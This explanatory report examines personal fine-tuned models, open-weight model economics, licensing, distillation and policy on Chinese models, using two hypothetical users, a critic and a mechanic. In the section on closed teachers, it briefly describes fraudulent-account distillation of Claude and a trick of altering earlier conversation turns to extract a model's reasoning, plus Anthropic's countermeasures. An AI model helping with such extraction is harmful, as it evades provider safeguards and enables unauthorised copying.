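Drago and Laine hope that a personal model can capture its owner's judgement as well as her style, but the evidence for judgement is weaker. Wigbels and colleagues trained an adapter for each of 150 people on the web pages in their Google search histories. Each adapter predicted held-out pages from its owner's history better than pages from other people's. On 36 general-knowledge questions that the owners had already answered, training made the models more likely to answer correctly, but no better at picking their owners' answers and less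 likely to make their owners' particular mistakes. This may partly reflect the tiny base model, which had 0.6 billion weights, and the fact that people forget much of what they read. Still, a model can absorb what someone has read without coming to think like her. Belova and colleagues similarly note that small models trained on a specialist field often become fluent in it without learning to reason deeply about it.

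### Copying a writer's voice

Style is easier to test, and the results vary widely. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (Sawant, 2026) tested whether a model could imitate 50 bloggers when only its prompt was changed. A program for recognising authors gave real posts by the same blogger a similarity of 0.756 and posts by different bloggers 0.626. The imitations scored between 0.484 and 0.508, so they resembled the target blogger's writing less than other bloggers' posts did. This fits Gwern's complaint that chatbots can't imitate him. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) covered more than 400 ordinary writers and found that models imitated news and email better than informal blogs and forums.

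Fine-tuning can make a model much better at imitating a particular writer. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared imitations of famous authors by AI models with those by graduates and students of leading writing programmes. When the models had only instructions and examples, expert readers strongly preferred the human imitations. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on an author's complete works, the same readers preferred the AI's version about 74% of the time for style and 58% of the time for quality. More text from an author didn't noticeably improve the result, though even the smallest collections were complete bodies of work.

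Chakravorty (2026), in *Small Is Enough*, had less success with 487 paragraphs from one scientist's papers. His adapters made AI-edited text sound more natural, but hardly any more like the scientist. He used models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, and the largest recovered no more of the style than the smallest. Scientific papers may contain less personal style than novels, especially when several people write them. The critic's reviews probably fall between the two.

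None of these experiments compared a small personal model with a current frontier model given the same records. Fable 5.2 with the mechanic's notes in its prompt might well diagnose cars better than any adapter she could train at home. The most impressive imitations also came from a closed model on OpenAI's servers. The evidence therefore supports making models personal more strongly than it supports running them locally.

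### Getting hold of the records

The critic is unusually lucky to have drafts of her reviews on her own disk. Many people's most useful records are on platforms or in their employers' systems.

European law helps people get their data from platforms. Article 20 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets them obtain the personal data they have provided to a company, in a machine-readable format, and move it elsewhere. It applies when the company processes the data on the basis of their consent or a contract with them. Regulators' guidance extends this right to data a company collects by observing someone, such as a search history, but not to conclusions the company draws from it. A separate right of access covers those conclusions, but doesn't require a format that is convenient for training a model. Some of the notes ChatGPT writes about its users may count as conclusions, which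 would exclude them from Article 20. The EU's Digital Markets Act goes further by requiring the largest platforms to give users free and continuous access to their data, so a personal model could in principle keep up with its owner's activity. California gives its residents a more limited right to a portable copy.

Exported data may still need a lot of work before it can be used to personalise a model. In Wigbels and colleagues' study, participants exported their histories with Google Takeout, Google's download tool, but the researchers used the files only as lists of web addresses. They then had to fetch the pages, remove menus and duplicates, and translate English text into German. Exported emails also contain other people's words, and a person's legal right to her data doesn't override the rights of others.

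These laws do much less for an employee. If the mechanic works for a chain, her diagnoses are in the chain's database and are mostly about cars and customers rather than her. Belova and colleagues note that organisations hold valuable documents they never publish, for reasons of privacy or intellectual property. In the United States, the chain would normally own the copyright in her written diagnoses too. If she leaves, she can take her skill to another garage but probably not the thousands of records that would teach it to a model, and the chain can still train on them.

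### Whether the value stays with its owner

Even a self-employed mechanic who owns all her notes could lose control of a model trained on them. A thief could run her adapter, a file of about 125 megabytes, on the same open-weight base model, and she might never know. She could keep the adapter in an enclave, where customers could query it without seeing the file, but they would still get its answers.

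A rival could use those answers to train a model. Suppose she charges $5 for a diagnosis, and the rival buys 1,000 of them, at 500 tokens each, for $5,000. Training on the answers three times would add less than $40 at the $25 per million tokens that Chakrabarty and colleagues assume for fine-tuning. Nobody knows whether 1,000 answers would capture her judgement. She could forbid such training in her terms of service, but she would have trouble telling the rival from a busy customer.

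Writers are more exposed because they publish their work. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning a model on one author and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81, about 0.3% of what a trained writer would charge for a manuscript of that length. The estimate excludes the human work needed to turn the output into a publishable book. The critic's magazine already has her archive and pays more than $81 for a single review. In interviews for *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), writers who had unknowingly preferred AI imitations described the technology as a threat to their livelihoods.

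A rival chain may not need to copy any particular mechanic. If most of what makes the mechanic good is common to good mechanics, the chain can learn it from its own staff's records. The preference experiment supports this, since group training provided most of the benefit. In the film-tagging experiment, a stranger's records were nearly useless, which suggests the opposite, but those users had idiosyncratic habits that mattered mainly to themselves. Similarly, an assistant that files the mechanic's photos the way she likes is useful to her, but no customer would pay for it.

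Her best protection may be that her knowledge keeps changing. A stolen adapter wouldn't include the fault she discovered last week, though this advantage lasts only as long as she keeps learning things that others don't. It also wouldn't include a customer's trust that she will put things right if the diagnosis is wrong, which depends more on her reputation than on her model.

### Workshop Labs and Inkling

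A product page from Workshop Labs, Drago and Laine's company, promised "AI that makes you irreplaceable". Users would connect their email, documents and calendar to a system called Garden, which would learn their voice, taste and knowledge and update itself as new material arrived. The company promised complete privacy, but Garden wasn't local. The page's web address belonged to Tinfoil, so Workshop Labs was apparently using Tinfoil's enclaves.

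In April 2026 Workshop Labs announced that it was joining Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. Their stated aims were similar. Thinking Machines says it wants everyone to be able to make AI work for "their unique needs and goals". Its main product at the time was Tinker, a service for fine-tuning open-weight models on rented machines. Customers can download the weights they have trained, according to Sacra's *Tinker becomes metered model infrastructure*, so they can leave without losing their work.

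In July, Thinking Machines released its own model, Inkling, with open weights and an Apache 2.0 licence. The company described it as "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed", and recommended it as a base for customisation. Techzine reports that, as a demonstration, the company had Inkling use Tinker to fine-tune itself. *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (Axios, 2026) reports that Inkling's final training used text from other open models, including Kimi K2.5.

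Inkling has 975 billion weights and uses 41 billion of them at a time, according to IBM. At 4 bits per weight, it takes up about 488 GB and would barely fit on the $22,299 Mac Studio. Training an adapter 0.8% as large would take about 60 GB more, which is too much for that machine. The company previewed a lighter version, Inkling-Small, and promised to release its weights after testing.

For now, the mechanic would have to send her records to Tinker, download the result and find a host willing to run it. She would then own a personal version of a large model, which is much of what Drago and Laine wanted for her. But the garage chain can use Tinker as easily as she can, and it has more records. Axios attributes the growing demand for open-weight models to companies looking for cheaper AI that they can customise.

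## Who will keep releasing model weights

The mechanic can tune Inkling only because Thinking Machines paid to train it and then released the weights for free. Every local model depends on a developer doing this. Users can keep their copies for as long as they like, but they have no say in whether anyone will release a better model next year.

### What training costs

Training a model takes roughly six arithmetic operations for each active weight and each token of text:

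training operations ≈ 6 × active weights × tokens

Training a dense model with 27 billion weights, a size that suits the critic's Mac, on 30 trillion tokens takes about 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations. Her Mac would need about 5,000 years to do this, so a developer would rent data-centre chips such as Nvidia's B300. The B300 cost $7.19 an hour in late November, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The table assumes that each B300 does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second.

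| Model | Operations | B300 hours | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop-sized, 3 billion active weights | 5.4 × 10²³ | 150,000 | $1.1 million |
| Laptop-sized, dense, 27 billion weights | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.35 million | $9.7 million |
| Frontier | 10²⁶ | 28 million | $200 million |

The last row uses the figure Kaplan gave as an upper limit for most of this year's Claude models. A long contract would lower the rent, but these sums leave out salaries, failed experiments and data. Lambert's *Kimi K3*, in Interconnects, mentions Anthropic's billion-dollar budgets for data alone.

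A university or a small country could therefore pay to train a model that runs on a laptop. Only a large company, a well-funded start-up or a state can pay to train a frontier model, and each would need a reason to give the weights away.

### Why Chinese companies give models away

The strongest open-weight models have mostly come from China. Lambert, who has visited several of the companies, thinks they began releasing weights to gain users, attention and feedback, especially from Silicon Valley, where few people would have tried an unknown Chinese service. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, gave a similar explanation in a post on X (reproduced in onusoz, 2026). He thinks the companies are partly idealistic, but also know that few people would pay for Chinese models that trail the frontier.

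If Lambert and Ball are right, a company has less reason to publish its weights once its models are good enough to sell. Alibaba's record fits this. It used to offer its largest models only through its cloud service, then announced in July that it would release the weights of its 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen 3.8. In November it launched Qwen4-Max, which it said rivalled the leading American models, but did not release the weights.

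Moonshot had another reason to publish its weights. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3, it stopped accepting new subscriptions because it didn't have enough computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Once the weights were out, other companies could serve the customers that Moonshot couldn't. Ball suspects that American limits on chip exports helped cause China's open releases by creating this kind of shortage.

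Those limits can also prevent releases, because a company needs chips to train a model. Since 19 November, a US rule has required licences when Chinese companies use large amounts of advanced American computing power in other countries. According to a Reuters report in The Business Times, based on unnamed sources, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all such access. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but may now have to wait until 2027. Instead, it released GLM-5.4, a smaller model built on an existing one.

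The Chinese government's plans are harder to determine. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another committee of the US House reported in November that state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing were helping Chinese developers cover heavy losses. They think China wants foreign businesses to depend on its models before it charges for them, and say this "monetization phase has begun". The committees want Congress to support American rivals, so they have a reason to stress the danger. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, the Cornell professor Artzi (2026) also thinks Chinese industrial policy is probably involved, but says outsiders can't tell how independent the companies are.

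In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Kristian Stout (2026), who writes on technology policy, doubts that giving models away is a way to make foreigners pay later. Selling below cost pays off only if the seller can raise prices afterwards, and Stout finds it hard to see how a company could do that with weights it has already published. A developer can still charge for its next model and hope that customers who built their business on the last one will pay, but that won't work well while several other developers give away something similar.

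In June and July, China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreigners' access to the most advanced models, including open ones, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (Potkin, 2026). Later in July, Xi Jinping publicly committed China to open-source AI. China could do both under a system that a group of Chinese legal experts proposed in May. Basic open models would need only a simple filing, more advanced ones would need a security review, and the most sensitive would either be banned from publication or have to stay in China. The critic could probably still get new laptop-sized models from China under that system, but hosts abroad could lose the large ones.

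### Free models that sell chips and cloud services

Some American companies give models away to sell something else. Suppose a business spends $100,000 a year on AI and pays $60,000 of it to the developer of a closed model and $40,000 to the company whose computers run it. If a free model does the job equally well, the business can spend the whole $100,000 on computing. Economists call products that people use together complements, and a company can sell more of its own product by making the complement cheap. Stout gives the example of Linux, which copied much of what commercial operating systems did. Companies then made money from the phones and cloud services they built on it.

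Amazon released Ergo, its first open-weight model, on 1 December. Amazon (2026) says it did so because customers want control, and customers can take the weights elsewhere. But Amazon designed Ergo to run on its own chips and sells access to it through its cloud service, where the model generates more than 400 tokens a second, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). So Amazon can earn money from a free model as long as many customers find its cloud the best place to run it.

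Nvidia has an even broader interest, because it sells chips to almost everyone who trains or runs models. It publishes its own Nemotron models and has put about $800 million into Reflection AI, a start-up that released its first open-weight model, Beam, in October (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). Artzi points out that Nvidia also benefits if many companies train and run models and none grows large enough to design its own chips. Nvidia would probably still have this motive even if open models made no money themselves.

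Thinking Machines sells fine-tuning, so it needs good models for its customers to fine-tune. It has followed Inkling with a second generation, which includes the open-weight Inkling 2 Small.

American models could already replace much of what Chinese ones provide. On software tasks from Amazon's own work, Ergo scored 65.4% and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 58.6%. But Ergo trailed Kimi on eight of the nine public tests that Amazon reported, often by only a few points.

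But Amazon earns nothing when the critic runs a model on her own Mac, which can't hold Ergo anyway. She depends more on companies that publish small models, such as Google with Gemma. Google loses few Gemini sales by releasing a small model, because Gemini is much stronger.

Meta has shown how quickly a supplier can change its policy on releasing weights. *Life After Llama* describes how the company, whose Llama models did more than any others to make open weights popular, released its new flagship, Muse Spark, as a closed model in April 2026. In August it released Muse Glimmer, a group of models small enough for a laptop, and promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 as well. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg wrote a 6,500-word essay arguing that a handful of companies shouldn't control powerful AI and that America needed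 open models to compete with China's. He may well believe this, but he presumably held similar views when Meta decided to keep Muse Spark closed.

### Stricter licences for the largest models

A company can also publish weights but restrict how others use them. Before Meta's return, Alderson argued in *Open weights are quietly closing up* that licences were generally getting stricter. The only condition in Kimi K2.6's licence was that very large businesses display the model's name. K3 added a separate agreement for large companies that sell inference. Lambert lists a similar condition for the open version of Muse Spark. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence, but GLM-5.3 requires a security review from companies with revenue above $10 billion. Amazon wrote its own licence for Ergo, according to TrustList's *Ergo*.

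This trend has mostly not affected small models. Muse Glimmer has an Apache 2.0 licence, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2*, and Google loosened its terms with Gemma 4. DeepSeek has also become more permissive, even for large models.

The new conditions hardly affect a person who runs a model at home, but they could affect the critic when she rents a larger one. If every big host needs Moonshot's agreement to offer K3, Moonshot can charge hosts a fee or refuse some of them. The critic would then have fewer hosts to switch to if hers treated her badly.

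### When the teacher is closed

Many open models learn partly from closed ones through distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale. Artzi says if such accusations are true, open models are "largely hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp".

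Distillation probably doesn't explain most of K3's quality. Lambert and Ball both think the model is too good for that, as does Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind quoted in The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs to*. Ball's opinion counts for more than usual because his employer would gain if people thought Chinese companies could only copy.

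Anthropic has since made copying harder. In October it reported that it had stopped users from altering earlier parts of a conversation, a trick for extracting the model's reasoning, and had begun limiting or banning suspicious accounts. Zhou writes that, according to Anthropic, these measures cut the amount of reasoning others could extract by 90% to 99%. A source in the Reuters report partly blamed such safeguards for the delay to GLM-5.5. So distillation seems to matter to at least one leading Chinese developer, even if Moonshot could do without most of it.

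Small models depend more heavily on distillation, usually from a larger model by the same developer. If the larger model is open, anyone can distil it well, because its weights give the probability of every possible next token. A closed model's provider may return only the chosen token, so the small model needs many more examples to learn the same thing.

When Alibaba keeps Qwen4-Max closed, it can still use the model to teach small Qwen models and publish those. But outsiders can't do the same without Alibaba's permission, so they can't use it to make small models that Alibaba doesn't want to make. If the leading American companies block distillation and the Chinese companies close their largest models, open models of every size will probably improve more slowly. Alderson adds that distillation can't replace a base model, because a developer still needs a capable student model to teach.

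### Public projects

Governments and charities can pay for models without selling anything. In Switzerland, a public consortium trained a model called Apertus on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code, Mozilla reports. The larger version has 70 billion weights, so at 4 bits per weight it takes 35 GB and fits on the critic's Mac. The consortium trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which by the same formula would cost about $13 million at the November rent.

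In the United States, the non-profit Ai2 publishes the Olmo models with their data and code. The largest Olmo 3 model, from November 2025, has 32 billion weights. Ai2 isn't wholly independent of the AI industry. Nvidia and the US National Science Foundation committed $152 million to it in 2025, and about half of that came from Nvidia.

These models are valuable to researchers, who can see exactly what went into them, but they aren't as capable as the best commercial models. Artzi explains why the example of open-source software doesn't apply here. A programmer who works on Linux in her spare time gives mainly her labour, but training a model also takes chips and electricity, which cost far more than volunteers can usually give.

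A public body could protect home users without matching the most capable models. A government that spent $100 million a year could pay the computing bill for several laptop-sized models and many failed experiments. It would also need good researchers, who can earn much more at a company. Above all, it would have to keep spending after the first model, because a home user gains little from a public model that nobody updates.

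### Training on many people's machines

People who don't want to depend on a company or a government have proposed training models together over the internet. This is possible in terms of raw computing power. If a gaming card does 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 100,000 of them could do 10²⁶ operations in about four months, and each owner would pay about $300 for electricity.

Memory and communication are much harder to provide. Full training of even a 27-billion-weight model needs far more memory than one gaming card has, so several owners would have to hold parts of the same model. In the usual method, the machines also share their adjustments after each of many thousands of steps. At 16 bits per weight, each set of adjustments is 54 GB, which takes nearly two and a half hours to send over a home connection that uploads 50 megabits a second.

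Newer methods let each machine do a lot of work alone before sending a compressed summary. A group that anyone could join used such a method to train Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Its organisers published it in March 2026 and described it as the largest run of this kind. By the formula above, training took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, which is half a percent of 10²⁶ and slightly fewer than for any model in the table.

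The result was impressive, but the participants used groups of data-centre chips rather than gaming cards. Such training could let many small companies and universities pool their hardware, but it doesn't yet let the critic and her neighbours replace Alibaba. The critic and her neighbours could help more with later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, because machines can attempt problems separately and send back only the successful answers.

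### Washington considers a ban

American officials have repeatedly thought about restricting Chinese open models. In 2025 they considered blacklisting several Chinese developers and making American hosts of Chinese models liable for security breaches. Colleagues stopped these plans because they feared regulation would hold back innovation, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Bloomberg's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model 'Exploitation' by Chinese Rivals* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the White House promised to help American companies detect unauthorised distillation.

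Kimi K3's release on 16 July revived the idea of a ban. Officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a rule barring American cloud companies from doing business with the Chinese developers. OpenAI and Anthropic pressed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals, while Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta organised against these measures, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises New York Times reporting.

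The opponents published their joint letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on 24 July. They argue that open weights let businesses use cheap models for ordinary tasks, keep control of their own data and avoid being tied to one provider. They admit that nobody can recall released weights, but say that defenders need strong models too and that closed models can also fail or leak. They ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions", give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, and distinguish ordinary distillation, which developers use routinely, from illegal copying.

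Some of the companies that signed would sell or use the extra computing power they asked for. OpenAI signed later, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. Signing doesn't necessarily contradict its earlier lobbying, because a company can support open weights in general and still want limits on Chinese ones.

In August the White House settled on a voluntary system in which companies submit closed models for review before release. The framework explicitly leaves released open models unrestricted, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). By mid-October the government still hadn't blacklisted any Chinese developer over distillation, Zhou writes. Congress was considering narrower measures. One bill would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models, and a Senate defence proposal would extend a similar rule to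 models that others fine-tuned, quantised or distilled from them. If the Senate proposal became law, a defence contractor might avoid a personal model built on Qwen even if it ran on an employee's own laptop.

A general ban would have been hard to enforce. Stout explains that blacklisting a developer restricts what Americans may export to it but doesn't stop them from downloading its files. The law that presidents use for many sanctions also exempts informational material, which might protect a free model file. The government has more power to prevent new releases than to remove models already released. The chip rule of 19 November, which took effect without a ban on any model, may reduce the supply of new models more than the proposals that caused the argument in July.

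### Ball's argument about investment

Ball calls banning open source "one of the dumber motifs of AI policy discussion". He objects to open weights on economic grounds, writing that they are "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow AI progress, because they discourage companies from investing in more computing power. According to cloudmagazin (2026), he clarified when pressed that open models help AI spread about as well as closed ones do, but slow the advance of the frontier.

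Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), says that the most advanced models earn well for only a few months before competition appears and profits shrink. Suppose a new model earns its developer $500 million a month until an open one matches it, and $100 million a month afterwards. If the open model takes six months to arrive, the developer earns $3.6 billion in the first year. If it takes three months, the developer earns $2.4 billion. The developer could afford a $3 billion successor in the first case but not in the second.

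Lambert agrees that this would reduce investment by cutting the companies' profits and valuations. But he thinks the effect is modest and good for society. Slower progress at the frontier would give people more time to deal with its dangers, while cheap open models would spread the benefits to more businesses.

Stout is more doubtful that open weights will end investment in frontier models. He argues that customers will keep paying for the best model if they still want it, and that if they don't, the extra quality wasn't worth the price. He adds that Ball can't plausibly predict an end to investment and also call the frontier valuable. But both of Ball's claims can be true. In the example above, the best model is worth $500 million a month, and the developer still can't afford a successor because its lead is too short.

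The evidence so far favours Lambert's milder version. Anthropic has earned large revenues while open models were only months behind. That could change if the lag shrank to a few weeks or if each new model cost much more than the last. Open developers would then suffer as well, since they would have fewer advances to copy.

Ball also predicts that if private companies can't pay for progress, the state will, and that this could end in "full AI communism". He says that while he was in government, people asked him to support a federal data centre costing at least $10 billion so that start-ups could train models and give them away. Stout replies that private companies have long paid for free software without help from the state. Models need more money than software, as Artzi says, so some public funding may be necessary. But the Swiss model cost a tiny fraction of what Ball was asked to support,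 and it hasn't stopped Swiss residents from buying private models such as Claude.

### If the releases stopped

If every developer stopped publishing weights tomorrow, the critic's model would work as it does now. She could still fine-tune it on new reviews, and the mechanic could still use retrieval to give her model notes about cars that came out after it was trained. Someone would have to keep the software working on new computers, but volunteers could probably do that.

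Home models might even improve for a while. Developers could use the largest open models as teachers for better small ones, then train them further with reinforcement learning. Today's best laptop-sized model is well behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, so small models have room to improve before the teacher's ability limits them.

Meanwhile, closed models would move further ahead. Suppose the best open model was three months behind when releases stopped, and the length of task that closed models can finish kept doubling every 5.5 months. After one more year, closed models could finish tasks 6.6 times as long as the open model could, and after two years, 30 times as long. This would affect the mechanic mainly where she competes with other garages. An old model's knowledge would also become more and more out of date unless it was given newer information.

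Supply is more likely to shrink gradually than to stop at once. Some signs of this would appear early.

| Sign | Situation in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Developers keep their best models closed | Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max; Moonshot and Amazon published theirs |
| New versions take longer | GLM-5.5 is late; Moonshot may need a year between major releases |
| Weights arrive long after the hosted version | Moonshot promised K3's weights within 11 days |
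| Licences restrict individuals as well as large companies | Few of the new conditions affect home users |
| Closed developers block distillation | Anthropic reports a cut of 90% to 99% in extractable reasoning |
| Governments limit publication | China has discussed it; the United States decided against a general ban |
| Small models stop improving | No clear sign; Meta returned to laptop-sized models in August |

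The critic should watch the last row most closely. A flagship model being closed matters to her mainly because developers might have used it to train the next model that fits on her Mac, and she might not notice the loss for a year or more.

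## Who uses local models, and what would sustain demand

Developers have more reason to keep publishing laptop-sized models if many people run them. It is hard to tell how many do, because a model running on a user's own computer doesn't contact the company that made it. In *Why AI Wants to Be Local*, Lorica (2026) interviewed Pete Warden, whose company makes speech models that run on the user's own device. Warden thinks most people have never heard of local models because it is very hard to make money from them, so the big companies advertise their subscriptions instead.

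People estimate demand for local models by counting downloads, active users of local software, sales of computers that can run them, or traffic to hosted open-weight models. Of these, only the number of active users comes close to measuring local use.

### What the counts include

OpenClaw is a free AI agent that people install on their own computers, where it can manage files, browse the web and answer messages. In February 2026 it was downloaded more than 905,000 times a week from npm, a public library of code, according to the Openclaw Newsletter. But the *OpenClaw / Claude Subscriber Research Brief*, a thinly sourced summary of press reports, puts its best estimate of total installations at 500,000 or more. Both figures could be right, because npm counts a download each time a computer fetches the package, including for updates and automated tests.

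Ollama, a program that downloads and runs an open-weight model with one command, reported 8.9 million monthly active developers in July, twice as many as in January, and was adding close to a million installs a week, according to The Next Web's *Ollama raises $65M as its open-model runner hits nearly 9M developers*. At that rate, half a year would bring about 26 million installs, yet monthly users rose by only about 4.5 million. Installs were probably slower in January, but many must have been repeat installs or made by people who soon stopped using the program.

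Some of the 8.9 million people Ollama counts may not run anything at home, because Ollama also rents out models that are too big for a laptop and describes its service as covering both local and rented models. Even if all of them ran local models, they would be few compared with ChatGPT's users. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users this spring, over 50 million of whom paid. But Ollama's figure leaves out people who use other programs, such as LM Studio, and people whose phone or browser came with a model built in. Counting built-in models would make local AI look much more popular, but many people with those devices or browsers never chose to have a model.

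Computer sales are harder to interpret. *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here* (Ackerman, 2026) describes new laptops built around an Nvidia chip, with up to 128 GB of memory and prices up to $6,000. Ackerman expects them to be good for games and video work too, so some buyers may never run a language model. Sales figures also leave out people who run one every day on a laptop they already own. High prices may reflect competition from data centres for the same memory rather than demand from households.

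The most impressive figures for open-weight models come from hosted services. OpenRouter passes developers' requests to hundreds of models on other companies' servers. Mozilla reports that Google's models received the most requests there for 51 weeks, until DeepSeek overtook them on 3 August 2026. That month, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter had open weights. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports that at Vercel, which runs a similar service, the open-weight share of tokens rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August.

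None of the OpenRouter traffic ran on the user's own computer. The figures also leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they mainly describe customers who like to compare providers. They are good evidence that hosts of open-weight models can compete with closed providers, but almost no evidence of whether people want to run a model at home.

Mozilla estimates that open models account for about a third of AI usage but only 4% of the revenue. If both figures describe the same market, a unit of open-model use brings in about a twelfth as much as a unit of closed-model use. Customers benefit from paying less, but developers have less reason to keep training open models.

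### Why developers give up on open models

In May 2026, the research firm SlashData and Mozilla surveyed 1,494 developers around the world who were adding AI to their applications. According to SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones. Half used both, 29% used only open models and 21% only closed ones.

Developers had more trouble getting open models into finished products. Of those who used open models, 51% ran them in production, compared with 63% of those who used closed models. Multiplying these rates by the share of developers who used each kind gives about 40% of everyone surveyed with an open model in production and about 45% with a closed one.

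The most common complaint about open models was the cost of computing, which 27% of developers mentioned. Security, privacy or compliance came next at 26%, followed by maintenance at 24% and the difficulty of deploying or scaling a model at 23%. Only 17% said the models weren't good enough. Mozilla also compared developers who had given up on open models with those still using them. The two groups mentioned cost and compliance about equally often, but those who had given up were more likely to mention the work of running the models. So although more developers complain about cost, the work of running the models seems more likely to make them give up.

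Large companies don't seem to be much better than small ones at getting open models into production. Among professional developers who used closed models, 54% had them in production at businesses with up to 50 employees, and 73% did at companies with more than 1,000. Among those who used open models, the share stayed between 53% and 57% across company sizes. SlashData infers that companies can't solve the problem just by spending more, and that open models need better tools. That seems plausible, though large companies may also find it easier to get approval for a closed model that comes with a contract and support.

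Renting an open-weight model from a host would remove much of the upkeep, and many engineers prefer this. Amplify Partners' *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026) surveyed more than 1,000 engineers who build with AI. They were more likely to buy a service to run models than any other part of their AI systems. 45% had bought one, and 23% had built their own.

In both surveys, most people who used open models also used closed ones. In SlashData's survey, 37% of those who used open models used no closed ones, compared with under 10% in Amplify's. Amplify is an investor that worked with two American software companies, so its sample may include fewer developers in China, where open models are especially popular.

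We can't learn much from these surveys about the critic, who is choosing a model for herself rather than for a product. Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, studied people in a situation closer to hers: members of r/LocalLLaMA, a large online forum about running models at home. They used software to sort more than 52,000 posts by topic and read a selection closely. Members wanted privacy, reliability, fewer refusals and the chance to experiment. They complained that the software was hard to learn and that closed models were better at some things, such as handling many languages. The posts end in January 2025, and people who join such a forum are much keener on local models than the general public is.

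### Ten million people try Muse

Consumers have been quick to try Meta's hosted agent, Muse. It launched in September 2026, and within a month and a half more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Ollama, a tool for running models locally, took three years to reach 8.9 million monthly users worldwide.

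However, creating an account is more like a download than regular use. *Meta Bets Its Future on Muse as Zuckerberg Pitches Personal Superintelligence* (2026) cites a report by The Information that about 500,000 people used Muse in its first week. Threads, Meta's rival to X, reached 100 million users in five days, so Muse didn't grow unusually fast for a Meta product.

Muse can fill in forms, book tables and pay bills once a user connects it to her email and bank accounts. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) calls it a "secure, private personal AI agent", though Meta hosts it. Many people evidently accept that assurance or don't think much about it. Muse is also free, while the owner of a home agent has to buy a computer first. Bell (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*, reports that Zuckerberg expects Muse to earn more per user than Meta's apps, so Meta can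 afford to give it away for some time.

### OpenClaw at home, its model elsewhere

OpenClaw is an alternative to Muse that runs at least partly on the owner's computer. The program, its settings and its memory of past tasks stay there, but the language model that determines its actions can run anywhere. OpenRouter's *Top AI Models Used by OpenClaw* ranks the hosted models that OpenClaw users call through its service. It doesn't include a count of users who run a model at home, so it can't be used to calculate what share of OpenClaw users depend on hosted models.

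The installer makes both choices easy. Since September it has looked for an existing Claude, Codex or Ollama setup on a Mac, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Improves User Onboarding* (2026). On a Windows PC with an Nvidia graphics card and at least 24 GB of memory, it suggests local models with around 30 billion weights. Owners of smaller machines will probably connect to a host.

If the mechanic runs OpenClaw in her garage and connects it to Claude, Anthropic still receives the text the agent sends, such as a customer's email, and can still raise the price or cut her off. But she can change models without moving her files or rebuilding the agent's memory.

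Hosted agents have copied much of what made OpenClaw popular. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* reports that Claude can take over a person's computer, take instructions through messaging apps and repeat tasks on a schedule. It also found Claude much easier to install, because OpenClaw users had to type commands and set up the models themselves.

OpenClaw's newer installers have removed some of that work. Two technology journalists' experiences also suggest that the difficulty of setting up local AI depends heavily on what a person wants it to do. In July, Ahmed described his trouble getting the agent to work on modest hardware (*Setting up OpenClaw isn’t as straightforward*, 2026). In October, Hunt had a local model running on his laptop in about five minutes (*As a relative AI novice, I set up free local AI*, 2026). Ahmed was setting up an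 agent, which needs permissions and connections that a simple chat program doesn't. *Local AI Weekly #11* (Prakash, 2026) says local AI used to feel like a weekend project but is maturing. In November, llama.cpp, which many of these programs are built on, reached version 1.0.

### Privacy

Ackerman thinks many people are drawn to local AI mainly because their data never leaves the machine. Mozilla reports that developers rank privacy and cost among their top reasons for choosing a model.

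For most individuals, though, privacy probably isn't worth the price of a new computer. People in Zou's survey would pay an average of $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers out of their conversations. Over four years that comes to $538, about a fifth of the extra $2,600 that the critic would pay for a faster Mac with 128 GB of memory. The survey's choices were hypothetical, and a lawyer or a dissident might pay far more than the average.

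Private hosting is a serious competitor to local models because someone who already pays for an ordinary assistant can switch to a service like Maple for about the same price.

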